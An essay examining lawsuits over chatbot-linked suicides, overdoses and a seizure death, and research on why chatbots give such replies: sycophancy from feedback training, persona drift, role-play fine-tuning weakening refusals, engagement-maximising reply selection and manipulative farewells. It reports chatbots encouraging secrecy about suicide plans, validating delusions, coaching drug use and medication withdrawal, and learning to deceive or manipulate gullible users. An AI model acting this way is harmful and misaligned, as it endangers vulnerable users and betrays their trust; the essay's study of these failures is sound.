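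Joshua Enneking, 26, had told ChatGPT about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. His family alleges that it gave him information about obtaining and using the means of suicide, and that it told him the company would alert the authorities only about specific, imminent plans. He then described such a plan step by step, and no help came. He died in August 2025.

If that exchange is as the family describes it, ChatGPT misinformed him about the product he was using. Tuquero quotes OpenAI's website, which stated in December 2025 that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. A decent argument for that policy is that people may confide less if they fear a police visit. But a user who believes someone is watching may treat a detailed message as a call for help and wait for an answer. A chatbot can confidently describe an emergency procedure that does not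 exist as easily as it can make any other false statement.

**Reinforced delusions.** Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American, died on 2 October 2025 after long conversations with Google's Gemini. His father sued Google in March 2026, alleging that Gemini convinced Gavalas he was carrying out a secret plan to free his sentient AI wife while federal agents pursued him. Another of the November 2025 suits concerns a 48-year-old man who had received hospital treatment for a psychotic episode. According to his family, he then returned to ChatGPT, stopped therapy and took his own life in August 2025.

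A filter for suicidal language could miss most of such a conversation, because the user may be frightened or elated and say nothing about wanting to die. These cases also involve an illness that can cause delusions without a chatbot, so it is harder to determine how much the chatbot contributed. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, two plaintiffs with similar complaints, allege that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis over several months. Hill had hoped to communicate with a dead loved one, and Works had wanted a reliable source of information. Their lawyers say both are recovering, so unlike Gavalas, who is dead, they can answer questions about what they believed and why.

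Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died on 22 April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes him as a top pupil with no history of mental illness. His family's lawyers allege that over about three months ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering and death was freedom. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life lived well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. He believes the chats convinced his son that a person of good character was bound to suffer.

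Unlike the Raines, this family alleges that the bot planted the suicidal thoughts. In most of the other suits, the user already had them and the bot handled them badly. If true, the allegation would be more alarming, because screening for users already at risk would not have protected him. It is also harder to prove. Philosophers have long discussed suffering and death with teenagers, and frequent use of a word like "flourishing" is not evidence of encouragement. The lawyers say a police investigation found no family or emotional cause, but adolescents often hide suicidal thoughts, and Adam Raine's parents did not know about his.

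A 29-year-old American woman who died in February 2025 had spent months talking to a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. Her parents found the conversations five months later. Harry had told her to seek more help, as a human therapist might have done at first. But a human therapist could also have acted when she got worse, while Harry had no way to contact anyone. The case resembles Juliana Peralta's more than Adam Raine's because the chatbot's replies were mostly defensible but still not enough.

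A November 2026 lawsuit in North Carolina concerns a 13-year-old's use of Gemini on a school laptop. Parents who keep chatbots off a child's phone may have little control over which ones the child can use on a school computer.

### Drug and medication advice

A chatbot can also give fatal advice to someone who does not want to die. In May 2025 a 19-year-old American died of an overdose after combining several substances. He had been asking ChatGPT about drugs for years, and the surviving chat records include replies that encouraged risky use and advised him on how to get a stronger effect. On the night he died, he asked whether one substance would relieve the unpleasant effects of another, and ChatGPT told him it could.

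A pharmacist would have recognized a dangerous combination in that question and told him to stop, but ChatGPT apparently treated it as a question about comfort. Its earlier replies may have mattered as much as the last one, since years of chatty, mostly uneventful answers would give a teenager good reason to trust the next. There is a case for giving drug users frank information, because some will take drugs regardless and a flat refusal may send them to a worse source. But that information should begin with what could kill them, and it should not encourage them to take drugs.

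In the second case, a 31-year-old Chinese woman living in Seattle asked ChatGPT about taking less of her prescribed epilepsy medication because she felt it slowed her thinking. According to her parents, ChatGPT encouraged her and drew up a plan lasting several weeks, and by the end of it she was taking none. She died of a seizure in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI in October, and Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their argument that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

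Her complaint about the medicine was reasonable, and doctors do sometimes change or reduce such drugs, but they know the patient's history and can respond if seizures return. ChatGPT could write a schedule that looked like a doctor's, but it could not provide the supervision that makes one safe. A classifier trained to find suicidal intent would not have flagged her request. An assistant should have declined to write the plan, but it could have explained why people feel this side effect and helped her prepare for an appointment.

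Causation is easier to argue here than in the suicide cases, because fewer steps separate the advice from the death and none requires guessing how a despairing person would have felt after a better conversation. Stopping anti-seizure medication is a well-known cause of seizures, and the alleged plan led directly to her stopping. OpenAI could still respond that she already wanted to take less and might have done so on her own.

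### Whether chatbots cause or prevent suicides

A chat log records what a user and a bot wrote, and when. It can establish that the user told the bot about a plan, that the bot gave a particular piece of information, or that a referral came before or after that information. But calling the bot a cause of a death means claiming that the person would probably have lived if the bot had replied differently or had not been there, and a log cannot show that.

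Some parts of a chat log are better evidence than others that a chatbot contributed to harm. OpenAI says that Adam had found information about suicide elsewhere. If so, ChatGPT's answers may have added little to what he knew, although ChatGPT, unlike a web page, could tailor them to his questions. There is a more direct link to a lost chance of rescue in the exchange where Adam proposed leaving evidence for his family to find, which might have brought help that day, and ChatGPT argued against it. He might not have left it anyway, or his family might have missed it, but no other website was advising him on that decision.

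The rise in his use is much weaker evidence, although the complaint emphasizes it. Heavy use could have deepened his despair, but growing despair could equally have led him to use the chatbot more, or both could have happened together. The Jed Foundation's school survey left the same question open.

Counting the cases also cannot show whether a chatbot changes the risk of suicide. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If a billion ChatGPT users died at that rate, there would be about 90,000 suicides a year among them even if the product had no effect, and many of those people would have mentioned their troubles to it. The real figure will differ because the users are not a cross-section of the world, but a few dozen lawsuits are compatible with a chatbot that raises the risk, lowers it or has no effect. A 1% change in the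 rate would mean about 900 more or fewer deaths a year, and individual cases could not reveal it.

Harmful conversations are also much more likely to become public than helpful ones. A family that finds terrible messages on a dead child's phone may call a lawyer or a reporter, but if someone writes to ChatGPT at night, takes its advice to ring a friend and feels better by the weekend, the conversation will probably stay private.

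Some users report having been helped. The best-known evidence is *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024), a survey of 1,006 students using Replika. Thirty of them, about 3%, reported that Replika had halted their suicidal thinking. Supporters of companion apps often cite this result, and it deserves some weight, because 30 people is a lot to dismiss as mistaken.

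The survey does not establish that Replika prevents suicide. It had no comparison group, so there is no way to know how many of the 30 would have recovered without the app, as most people with suicidal thoughts do. It reached only people who were still using Replika, so it missed anyone who had left after a bad experience or had died. The version they used was also much older than today's products. The students who credit Replika and the bereaved families who blame a chatbot are both comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, which nobody observed, so it would be inconsistent to accept one group's testimony as proof and dismiss the other's.

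Clinical records avoid part of this problem because the clinicians who wrote them were not selling the product or suing over it. For *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, Olsen and colleagues (2026) searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. Some cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Other notes described helpful uses, such as companionship.

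The figure of 38 in 54,000 is a minimum and cannot be used as a rate, because a case could appear only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and the clinician chose to record it. Few clinicians were asking about chatbots in the early years of the period. The records are also no better than chat logs for establishing what would have happened without the chatbot. The study is mainly useful for confirming that apparent harms appear in ordinary psychiatric care as well as in law firms' files.

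Experiments can separate cause from coincidence, but so far they have measured milder outcomes. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people to different types of conversation with ChatGPT, by text or voice, for four weeks. Participants chose how much to use it, and those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it. Because the amount of use wasn't randomised, the study doesn't establish whether heavy use caused these problems, and the same doubt applies to Adam's rising hours.

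At the worldwide suicide rate, a trial that measured suicides would need roughly 17 million people in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting a 10% difference. Only the largest developers have that many users. They could run the trial without exposing anyone to extra danger by introducing an improved safeguard to randomly chosen groups at different times, as they already do with ordinary features. The greater obstacle is that developers usually don't know which of their users have died, so they would need to link accounts to death records, which would raise privacy problems. Suicide attempts and emergency visits are more common than deaths, so a trial measuring them could be smaller, but health services, not developers, hold those records.

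Nobody yet knows whether chatbots, on balance, cause or prevent suicides. They may do both for different people, and the same product may have encouraged one user to call a friend and discouraged another from doing so. Individual cases are still useful for judging particular replies. A developer can conclude without a trial of 34 million people that its assistant should never advise a suicidal boy to hide his plan from his mother.

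## How a chatbot comes to give the advice

### One reply, step by step

Besides the system prompt and the conversation, the text that a model continues can include notes the product has stored about the user (its "memory"). From this text, the model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The software draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is finished. If w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are the fragments of a reply, then

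p(reply | context) = p(w₁ | context) × p(w₂ | context, w₁) × p(w₃ | context, w₁, w₂) × …

Everything before the reply is context, so changing one line of a persona can change how likely each possible reply is. Many newer models write out reasoning before they answer, but they produce it in the same way, and it becomes part of the context.

The developer's training makes dangerous replies less likely, but rarely impossible. Suppose the chance of a dangerous reply is 1% on each turn of a bleak conversation. If the turns were independent, the chance of at least one over 100 turns would be about 63%. In practice, each reply becomes part of the context for the next, so one bad reply can make another more likely. Still, the calculation helps explain how Adam Raine's chats could contain both 100 referrals and some terrible advice.

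An invented example shows how a persona can change a chatbot's reply. A user has spent a month with a companion called Rowan, whose system prompt describes a devoted lover who cannot bear to be apart from the user. One night the user writes, "I'm so tired of this world. I just want to be wherever you are." A well-trained assistant without the persona or the history would probably ask what the user meant. But the model playing Rowan is continuing a love story, in which the likely answer is something like "Then come to me. I've been waiting for you." In the story this is a declaration of love, but a person close to suicide could read it as an invitation to die. The reply gives no information about methods and contains no word that a simple filter would catch.

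### What a persona changes

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a persona can increase a model's harmful answers. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, put harmful questions to three open-weight models. With no persona, the models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. When the researchers first told each model to play someone likely to comply, the rate rose to between 65.3% and 88.5%, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the personas caused the increase. But the personas came from a collection designed to defeat refusals, so these figures don't show how often a model playing an ordinary romantic character would give harmful answers.

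The developer's training still affects a model that is playing a persona. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that safety training makes models worse at playing convincing villains. But a model can play a devoted lover very well, because the role doesn't require it to write anything that looks villainous. A model that refuses a direct request may also answer the same request when it is framed as part of a story.

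Companion apps mostly sell warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what warmth does to a model in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content, and retrained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. Then they asked each model factual questions, sometimes adding a remark about the user's feelings or a mistaken belief. In one example, the user felt down about everything and thought the Earth was flat, and the warm model sympathised and agreed that it was flat.

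Training models to be warmer raised their rate of wrong answers by 7.43 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals' when the user expressed sadness and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. The tendency to agree with users and validate their beliefs is called sycophancy.

Retraining can damage a model in many ways, so the researchers also retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, terse style. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better, so warmth probably caused the errors, although warm and cold writing may differ in other ways too. A preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), also describes a test in which the researchers used a system prompt to instruct two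 of the models to be warm. This had a similar effect, but a weaker and less consistent one. A deployer that only writes a friendly persona therefore takes on some of the same risk as one that retrains the model.

On a standard set of openly harmful requests, the warm models refused about as often as the originals. So a companion app could pass a refusal test and still agree too readily with a sad user. The experiment used questions with checkable answers, so it did not test statements like "everyone would be better off without me." But this is the sort of thing a suicidal person believes and tells a chatbot, and agreeing would be one of the worst replies it could give.

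### Learning from users' approval

Sycophancy can also come from training models on feedback. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can combine several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. User ratings are useful because a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but people also tend to like being agreed with, so training on their ratings can make a model more sycophantic.

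The best-known failure is an update to GPT-4o that reached ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users and also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes, including to memory and training data, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

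Some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on those results, a decision it later called wrong. None of the pre-release tests had measured sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April, the company had recognized the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began withdrawing the update the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

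The user trial is the most worrying part of this account, because it used much the same measure as the new reward. If users' approval pushes a model towards flattery, a trial that measures their approval will not reveal the problem.

The episode is suggestive but incomplete evidence about causes. Several things changed at once, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also can't explain the best-known deaths. Adam Raine died two weeks before its release, and Zane Shamblin died in July, long after OpenAI withdrew it. Both used GPT-4o, but any sycophancy they encountered was in versions that OpenAI considered normal.

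In a controlled experiment reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small, safety-trained Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In the therapy-style conversations, the user described a temptation, such as drug use, theft or violence, and gave a thumbs-up if the chatbot supported giving in to it. The original model almost never supported giving in, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging users to do so and sometimes advising them on how to go ahead.

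The researchers then made the test more realistic by having only 2% of the users reward encouragement. Background text described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice, and its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training. Adding ordinary safety examples helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in the therapy chats. In a travel-booking task, however, the model trained on the filtered data stopped telling outright lies about a failed booking and instead subtly tried to talk the user out of the trip.

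Because the researchers compared the same model before and after training, they could show that the feedback caused the change. But they decided which simulated users would reward harm, so the study doesn't measure how many real people would. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, far below the 2% in the experiment, and nobody has shown that the effect extends to a group that small. It would still be unwise to assume that sensible ratings from most users keep such a small group safe. Training on engagement could create a similar problem if people talk longest to a bot that agrees with them.

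### What role-play training can undo

A deployer that wants a more vivid character may retrain the model as well as giving it instructions. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, trained 95 versions of a small Llama model, each to play a different character. The original model refused 98.46% of harmful requests in a standard test, while the retrained versions refused 74.78% on average.

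Refusal rates varied widely between characters. The version trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer in a series of horror films, refused only 23.5% of the requests, while the one trained as Queen Catherine refused 94%. Earlier researchers had found that retraining a model on even harmless material can weaken its refusals, probably because retraining changes many of the same parameters that the developer's safety training had set.

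The loss also depended on the original model. When the team trained three models on ten characters each, average refusals on the same test fell from above 98% to 76.4% for Llama, 88.2% for Alibaba's Qwen and 93.1% for Google's Gemma. After the training, deliberate attacks on the models' safeguards succeeded much more often against Llama but slightly less often against the other two. The researchers suspect that role-play training had made the models worse at decoding the scrambled text that some of these attacks rely on.

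They also found a training method that avoids most of the damage. It picks out the training examples most likely to make a given character unsafe, and keeps the model close to its original behaviour on those. The Llama versions trained this way refused 92.5% of harmful requests and played their characters about as well as before. So a deployer can have a lively character without giving up most of the model's refusals, at least in models of up to 9 billion parameters, the largest size tested. The test used openly harmful requests, not conversations with people in distress.

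This cause does not apply to every role-play product. Chai built Eliza on GPT-J, a raw text predictor that had no safety training to lose. A deployer that starts from such a model has to add its own protections.

### Drift in long conversations

In August 2025, the month Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. This gradual departure from a model's trained behaviour is called conversation drift, and it is closely related to what researchers call persona drift.

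OpenAI's admission that protection weakens in long conversations matters because the company can see far more of them than any outsider. But OpenAI published no measurements with the admission, so the public doesn't know how long a conversation must be before protection weakens, or by how much it weakens. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates meant to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges over time.

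One possible explanation is that the system prompt makes up a smaller share of the context as a conversation grows. A 500-word prompt is half of a 1,000-word context but 1% of a 50,000-word one. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which an older Llama model drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of conversation. The researchers who ran the experiment attributed the drift to the model giving less weight to the system prompt as the transcript grew.

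But a general assistant can drift even when its system prompt assigns it no character. To find out why, Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 characters and recorded their activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. The characters' activations differed most along one direction, with roles such as consultant and reviewer at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. The models' ordinary assistant behaviour was close to the consultant end. The researchers called this direction the Assistant Axis, and a model's position on it measures how assistant-like the model is at any point in a conversation.

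They then had other models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The target models stayed close to their assistant persona in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Since the coding conversations had the same limit on turns, length alone doesn't explain the difference. But Adam Raine's chats went on for months, and length may matter more on that scale.

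The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where a model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Drift therefore seems to be more a response to what the user writes than a gradual effect of long conversations. Emotional disclosures moved the models away from the assistant end, while practical questions kept them near it or brought them back. In one conversation, a model playing a criminal returned to its assistant range after several requests for ordinary explanations, then refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs.

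Harmful answers were also more common when a model was further from the assistant persona. The researchers gave one of the models a role and an unrelated question, measured its distance from the persona, and then asked a harmful question. The correlation between distance and harmful answers was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance alone was a poor predictor of how harmful a particular character's answers would be. The demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, though both were about equally far from the assistant persona.

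To find out whether the drift was causing the harm, the researchers intervened in the model's calculations. If h is the model's activation at some point, v is the direction of the Assistant Axis and τ is a chosen minimum, the method replaces h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activation lies towards the assistant end. The formula changes the activation only when this value is below the minimum, raising the value to the minimum and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. In the two models tested, this cut harmful answers to persona prompts by nearly 60% without reducing performance on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

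That result is strong evidence that the axis affects harmful behaviour, but it comes from prompts designed to force a persona on the model. There are only a few case studies of drift in emotional conversations. In one, a simulated user became attached to a Llama model, stopped wanting to talk to anyone else and finally wrote about leaving the world behind. The model replied approvingly that the user was "leaving behind the pain, the suffering, and the heartache" of the real world. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with the limit in place, the model's reply identified signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

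The replay is a useful comparison because the user's messages are identical in both versions. But it is a single conversation, and the team chose its settings after checking them against these case studies. The models were also smaller than those behind the leading assistants. OpenAI has admitted to a similar failure in its own product, so the general finding probably applies to larger models, but the 60% figure may not.

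### Hints that a chatbot takes literally

A model can also fail while behaving exactly like an assistant. Practical questions keep it close to its assistant persona, and some people reveal suicidal intent by asking one. Someone might mention a painful setback and then ask for a fact that would be harmless in most conversations but could help a person planning suicide. A human listener might connect the two, but a chatbot may express sympathy about the setback and then answer the question.

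Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to this kind of message in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health*. Drawing on a psychiatrist's expertise, they wrote ten short messages, two for each of five symptoms, including suicidal thoughts and delusions. They gave the models a system prompt based on professional guidelines for therapists, to help them perform as well as possible. In some runs, they also placed the message partway through a transcript of real therapy.

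The models responded appropriately to the suicidal messages only about 80% of the time. Across all five symptoms, GPT-4o and the newer Llama models scored below 80%, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists. Larger models were no better overall. Commercial therapy bots responded appropriately to only about half of the messages, although each bot received just ten. One of them, on an emotional support platform, said it was sorry about the user's bad news and then supplied the information.

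In one reply, GPT-4o expressed sympathy, suggested contacting a mental health professional and then answered the dangerous question anyway. The model had responded to the user's distress, so a failure to notice the hint can't fully explain the reply. A developer that improved only risk detection could still end up with a chatbot that replies this way.

The 80% figure is based on only two messages, and newer models may well do better. The test also does not establish why the chatbots failed. To find out, the researchers could have compared each message with a version that stated the suicidal intent openly and another that left out the setback. A plausible explanation is that developers train assistants on huge numbers of questions that they should simply answer. The 19-year-old who asked ChatGPT whether one drug would relieve the effects of another seems to have run into the same problem,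 though he was not suicidal.

Most people who ask such questions have ordinary reasons, so reading too much into the questions has drawbacks, and refusing them all would be absurd. But when the same message contains bad news, asking how the person is doing before answering would delay a harmless user by a few seconds.

### Mirroring on Replika and Character.AI

Most of these experiments used models that the researchers could retrain or instruct. Replika is a finished product, and outsiders can't see its system prompt or change its training. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, therefore tested it by having a language model play nine users with conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders, or with a hostile "incel" identity. Each simulated user had a paid account with Replika set as a boyfriend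 or girlfriend, and began with ordinary getting-to-know-you conversation. The researchers then steered the chats through 25 risky scenarios and collected 1,674 user messages, each with Replika's reply.

A program that sorts text into 28 emotional categories labelled 39.8% of Replika's replies as curious, 20.7% as caring, and almost none as disapproving or disappointed. In a separate classification, 90.9% of the replies supported the user or mirrored their words, and only 1.4% rejected something or set a boundary. The researchers judged 15.2% of all replies harmful. When a user stated an intention to do something risky and Replika replied with support or mirroring, the reply was harmful 71.8% of the time.

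Such support can sound kind and still do harm. To a depressed user who was withdrawing from other people, Replika wrote, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." Nearly half of its replies in that scenario were harmful, and the rate was above 60% in two of the eating-disorder scenarios. The rate was 6.2% in the scenario about self-harm as a way of coping and zero in the one about active suicidal thoughts.

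The zero is encouraging, and may mean that Replika has special handling for explicit statements about suicide. But it comes from a single scenario, and Replika responded badly to an equally explicit statement in the Singapore tests. The high rate for withdrawal also matters, because losing contact with other people can strengthen suicidal thoughts. A safeguard that responds only to explicit statements would miss users who are withdrawing but have not yet mentioned suicide.

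Juneja and Lomidze repeated the study on Character.AI, with the same users and scenarios, and judged 35.7% of 1,586 replies harmful. Most replies were not especially emotional, with 46.9% classed as neutral and 15.1% as caring. As on Replika, supportive or mirroring replies were often harmful when a user stated a risky intention, here 60.3% of the time.

The researchers argue that harm often comes from warmth without limits. Their results fit that view but are correlations, since nobody tested whether making Replika more disapproving reduced the harm. The labels also overlap in meaning, because a reply that supports a dangerous plan will almost always count as harmful, and one that redirects the person will almost always count as harmless. A language model assigned the labels, and it agreed with human judgements of harm in 86.8% of the cases the researchers checked. The Replika study is better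 evidence that the problem exists in products people use, but the warmth experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is better evidence of cause.

### Tracing a particular reply to its cause

Several of these causes may act together in a real conversation. Adam Raine was using a model trained partly for users' approval. His exchange with it was very long and full of emotional disclosures, and it had stored memories of what he had written before. OpenAI has reported that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company has no evidence that this happens in general. No one can tell from the log alone which of these factors produced the advice to hide his plan from his mother.

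An experiment might show why the model gave the dangerous reply. OpenAI could give the same version of the model the same conversation up to that reply and generate the next reply several hundred times, since chance affects each one. It could then repeat the test without the memories, with only the last few messages, or with an earlier version of the model. If the dangerous reply became rare when most of the transcript was missing, the long conversation would be the likely cause. If it stayed common, the model's training or the latest messages would be more likely causes. The test would not show whether a different reply would have saved him, but it could identify what needed fixing. Outside experts could run it only if OpenAI had kept that version of the model and gave them access to it.

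## Why entertainment bots are released with few safeguards

Deployers choose the base model and what its training rewards, so they could have avoided some of these failures. Makers of entertainment bots have explained their choices in research papers, interviews and replies to journalists. These explanations are useful evidence, but companies have little reason to publish unflattering motives, and for some apps outsiders can only infer the motive from the product.

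### Choosing replies that keep people talking

Chai has published its method in unusual detail. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) start from the view that engagement and entertainment are the critical things to optimise in a social chatbot. The paper came out in March 2023, the same month as Vice's report on Pierre's death.

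The method adds a second, smaller model that predicts whether a reply will keep the user talking. To train it, the team collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. A reply counted as engaging if the user then sent at least a set number of messages (two in the later tests).

When someone writes to the bot, the chatbot drafts four replies. The second model scores each draft, and the user sees only the winner. If R(r) is the predicted probability that the user will continue after reply r, the app sends

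r* = argmax R(r), over the drafts r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄

where argmax picks the draft with the largest value. The chatbot's own parameters stay the same, but users get a different selection of what it can write.

The team tested this on live users, comparing groups with and without the second model. Training the model on 12 million examples made conversations 51% longer on average, and the team reports increases of up to 70%. The team also followed new users for 30 days. When the model predicted only whether the user would continue, the share still using the app on day 30 rose by 12.1%. When it predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another, the share rose by 24.7%, though conversations hardly got longer. Predicting both raised the share by 30.3%. The replies that kept people talking longest were therefore not the ones most likely to bring them back, so a deployer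 that wants users to return has some reason to care about satisfaction as well as time.

The labels have a serious flaw for users in crisis, because they count a reply as a success when it prolongs the conversation. A reply that persuades a desperate man to close the app and ring his sister is recorded as a failure, while one that keeps him typing until four in the morning is recorded as a success. Nobody at Chai had to intend this, because it follows from the definition. The team reported conversation length, ratings and retention, but no measure of harm.

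Chai later continued this practice. In Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*, a podcast interview from early 2025, founder William Beauchamp said that the app now generated 16 candidate replies for each message. He explained that a scoring model can start by predicting whether the user will respond to a candidate. If not, he said, "don't bother sending it to the user." A typical session lasted 90 minutes.

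Beauchamp also described how the company chooses between whole models. Anyone can submit a model, 5,000 users rate it, and the result is ready in about three hours, compared with 30 days for the retention test used before. Although this is a good way to find a funnier chatbot, it is very poor at detecting a dangerous one. If Chai's users resembled ChatGPT's, seven or eight people in a group of 5,000 would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week, and fewer would in three hours. Even if they all rated the model honestly, their ratings would barely change the average.

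An invented example shows what a deployer gives up by scoring engagement alone. A user writes that his family would be better off without him, and the app drafts two replies. Reply A asks whether he is thinking of ending his life and urges him to call his brother. Reply B tells him that his family never understood him and asks him to stay up and talk. The engagement model scores A at 0.62 and B at 0.81. A separate classifier puts the risk of harm at 0.02 for A and 0.40 for B. Suppose the deployer combines the two:

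score = engagement − w × risk

Here w is the weight the deployer gives to risk. A scores 0.62 − 0.02w and B scores 0.81 − 0.40w, so B scores higher when w is below 0.5. At w = 1, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.41. A deployer that doesn't measure risk has in effect set w to zero, so its app sends B even if everyone at the company would be horrified to read it.

Measuring the wrong risk can be just as bad. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's safety measures as of June 2023. Before releasing a new persona, Chai sensibly ran thousands of past conversations through it and discarded the persona if an automatic classifier flagged its replies. But the team judged whether the platform as a whole was getting safer by the share of words in users' conversations that appeared on a list of unsafe words, including words about self-harm. The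 share fell after major updates, and the team concluded that the model was safe to deploy.

Eliza's promise that she and Pierre would live together in paradise would have passed that test. In the invented example, a classifier that looked only for such words might give B the same 0.02 as A, and B would then rank above A no matter how large w was.

### Appeals to users who try to leave

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, which gives the app a last chance to keep them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular companion apps by having a language model chat briefly with each and then say it was leaving, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, a hint at something the user would miss, or a role-played grab of the arm. The rate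 was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The researchers found no manipulation in the sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish.

One experiment tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a polite farewell then sent an average of 0.23 messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the bot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they sent an average of 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity explained much of that effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages that clingier farewells produced. Enjoyment explained neither. Many people kept replying out of politeness while repeating that they wanted to go.

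None of this proves that the companies wrote the appeals on purpose. A model could have learned them from novels, in which lovers often beg each other to stay, and users write many of the characters themselves. Chai, the company whose engagement method is best known, had the lowest rate of the five. But Flourish shows that an app can let users leave without such appeals, and a company that read its own transcripts would find them quickly.

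These tactics may not even be good for business. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app and criticise it to others. The needy and coercive versions had the largest effect. A company that judges each change by how much time users spend in the app that week could still keep the tactics, because it would see the extra messages immediately but wouldn't see the lost customers until later.

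Participants in the experiment had used the bot for only 15 minutes. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with companion chatbots, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. Some companions claimed to need the user's care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. Interviews with 16 volunteers can't show how common this is, but such a threat could be especially dangerous to a user who is already suicidal, because it presents suicide as a normal response to being left.

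Time spent on the app can also harm users even when every reply is harmless. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to lower well-being through reduced contact with other people, and questions whether engagement should be a main design goal.

### "Just entertainment"

Noam Shazeer, who co-founded Character.AI, stated the second reason most clearly in a September 2023 interview for the venture capital firm a16z, an investor in his company (Shazeer and Wang, *Universally Accessible Intelligence*, 2023). He said a doctor bot would be slow to launch because its makers would have to be very careful about false information. A friend bot could launch quickly because "it's just entertainment, it makes things up." He called making things up a feature, and asked what standard people hold a comic book to.

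Shazeer and his co-founder had come from Google, where they helped build an earlier chatbot model called LaMDA. The Spokesman-Review's *'Chat' with Musk, Trump or Xi* reported in October 2022 that Google was keeping LaMDA closely guarded while it developed safeguards. Shazeer told Wang that large companies faced too much "brand risk" to launch anything fun. He may well have been right about Google's motives. But if large companies hold back, the first products to reach the public will come from firms with less to lose, which will often have fewer people to work on safety.

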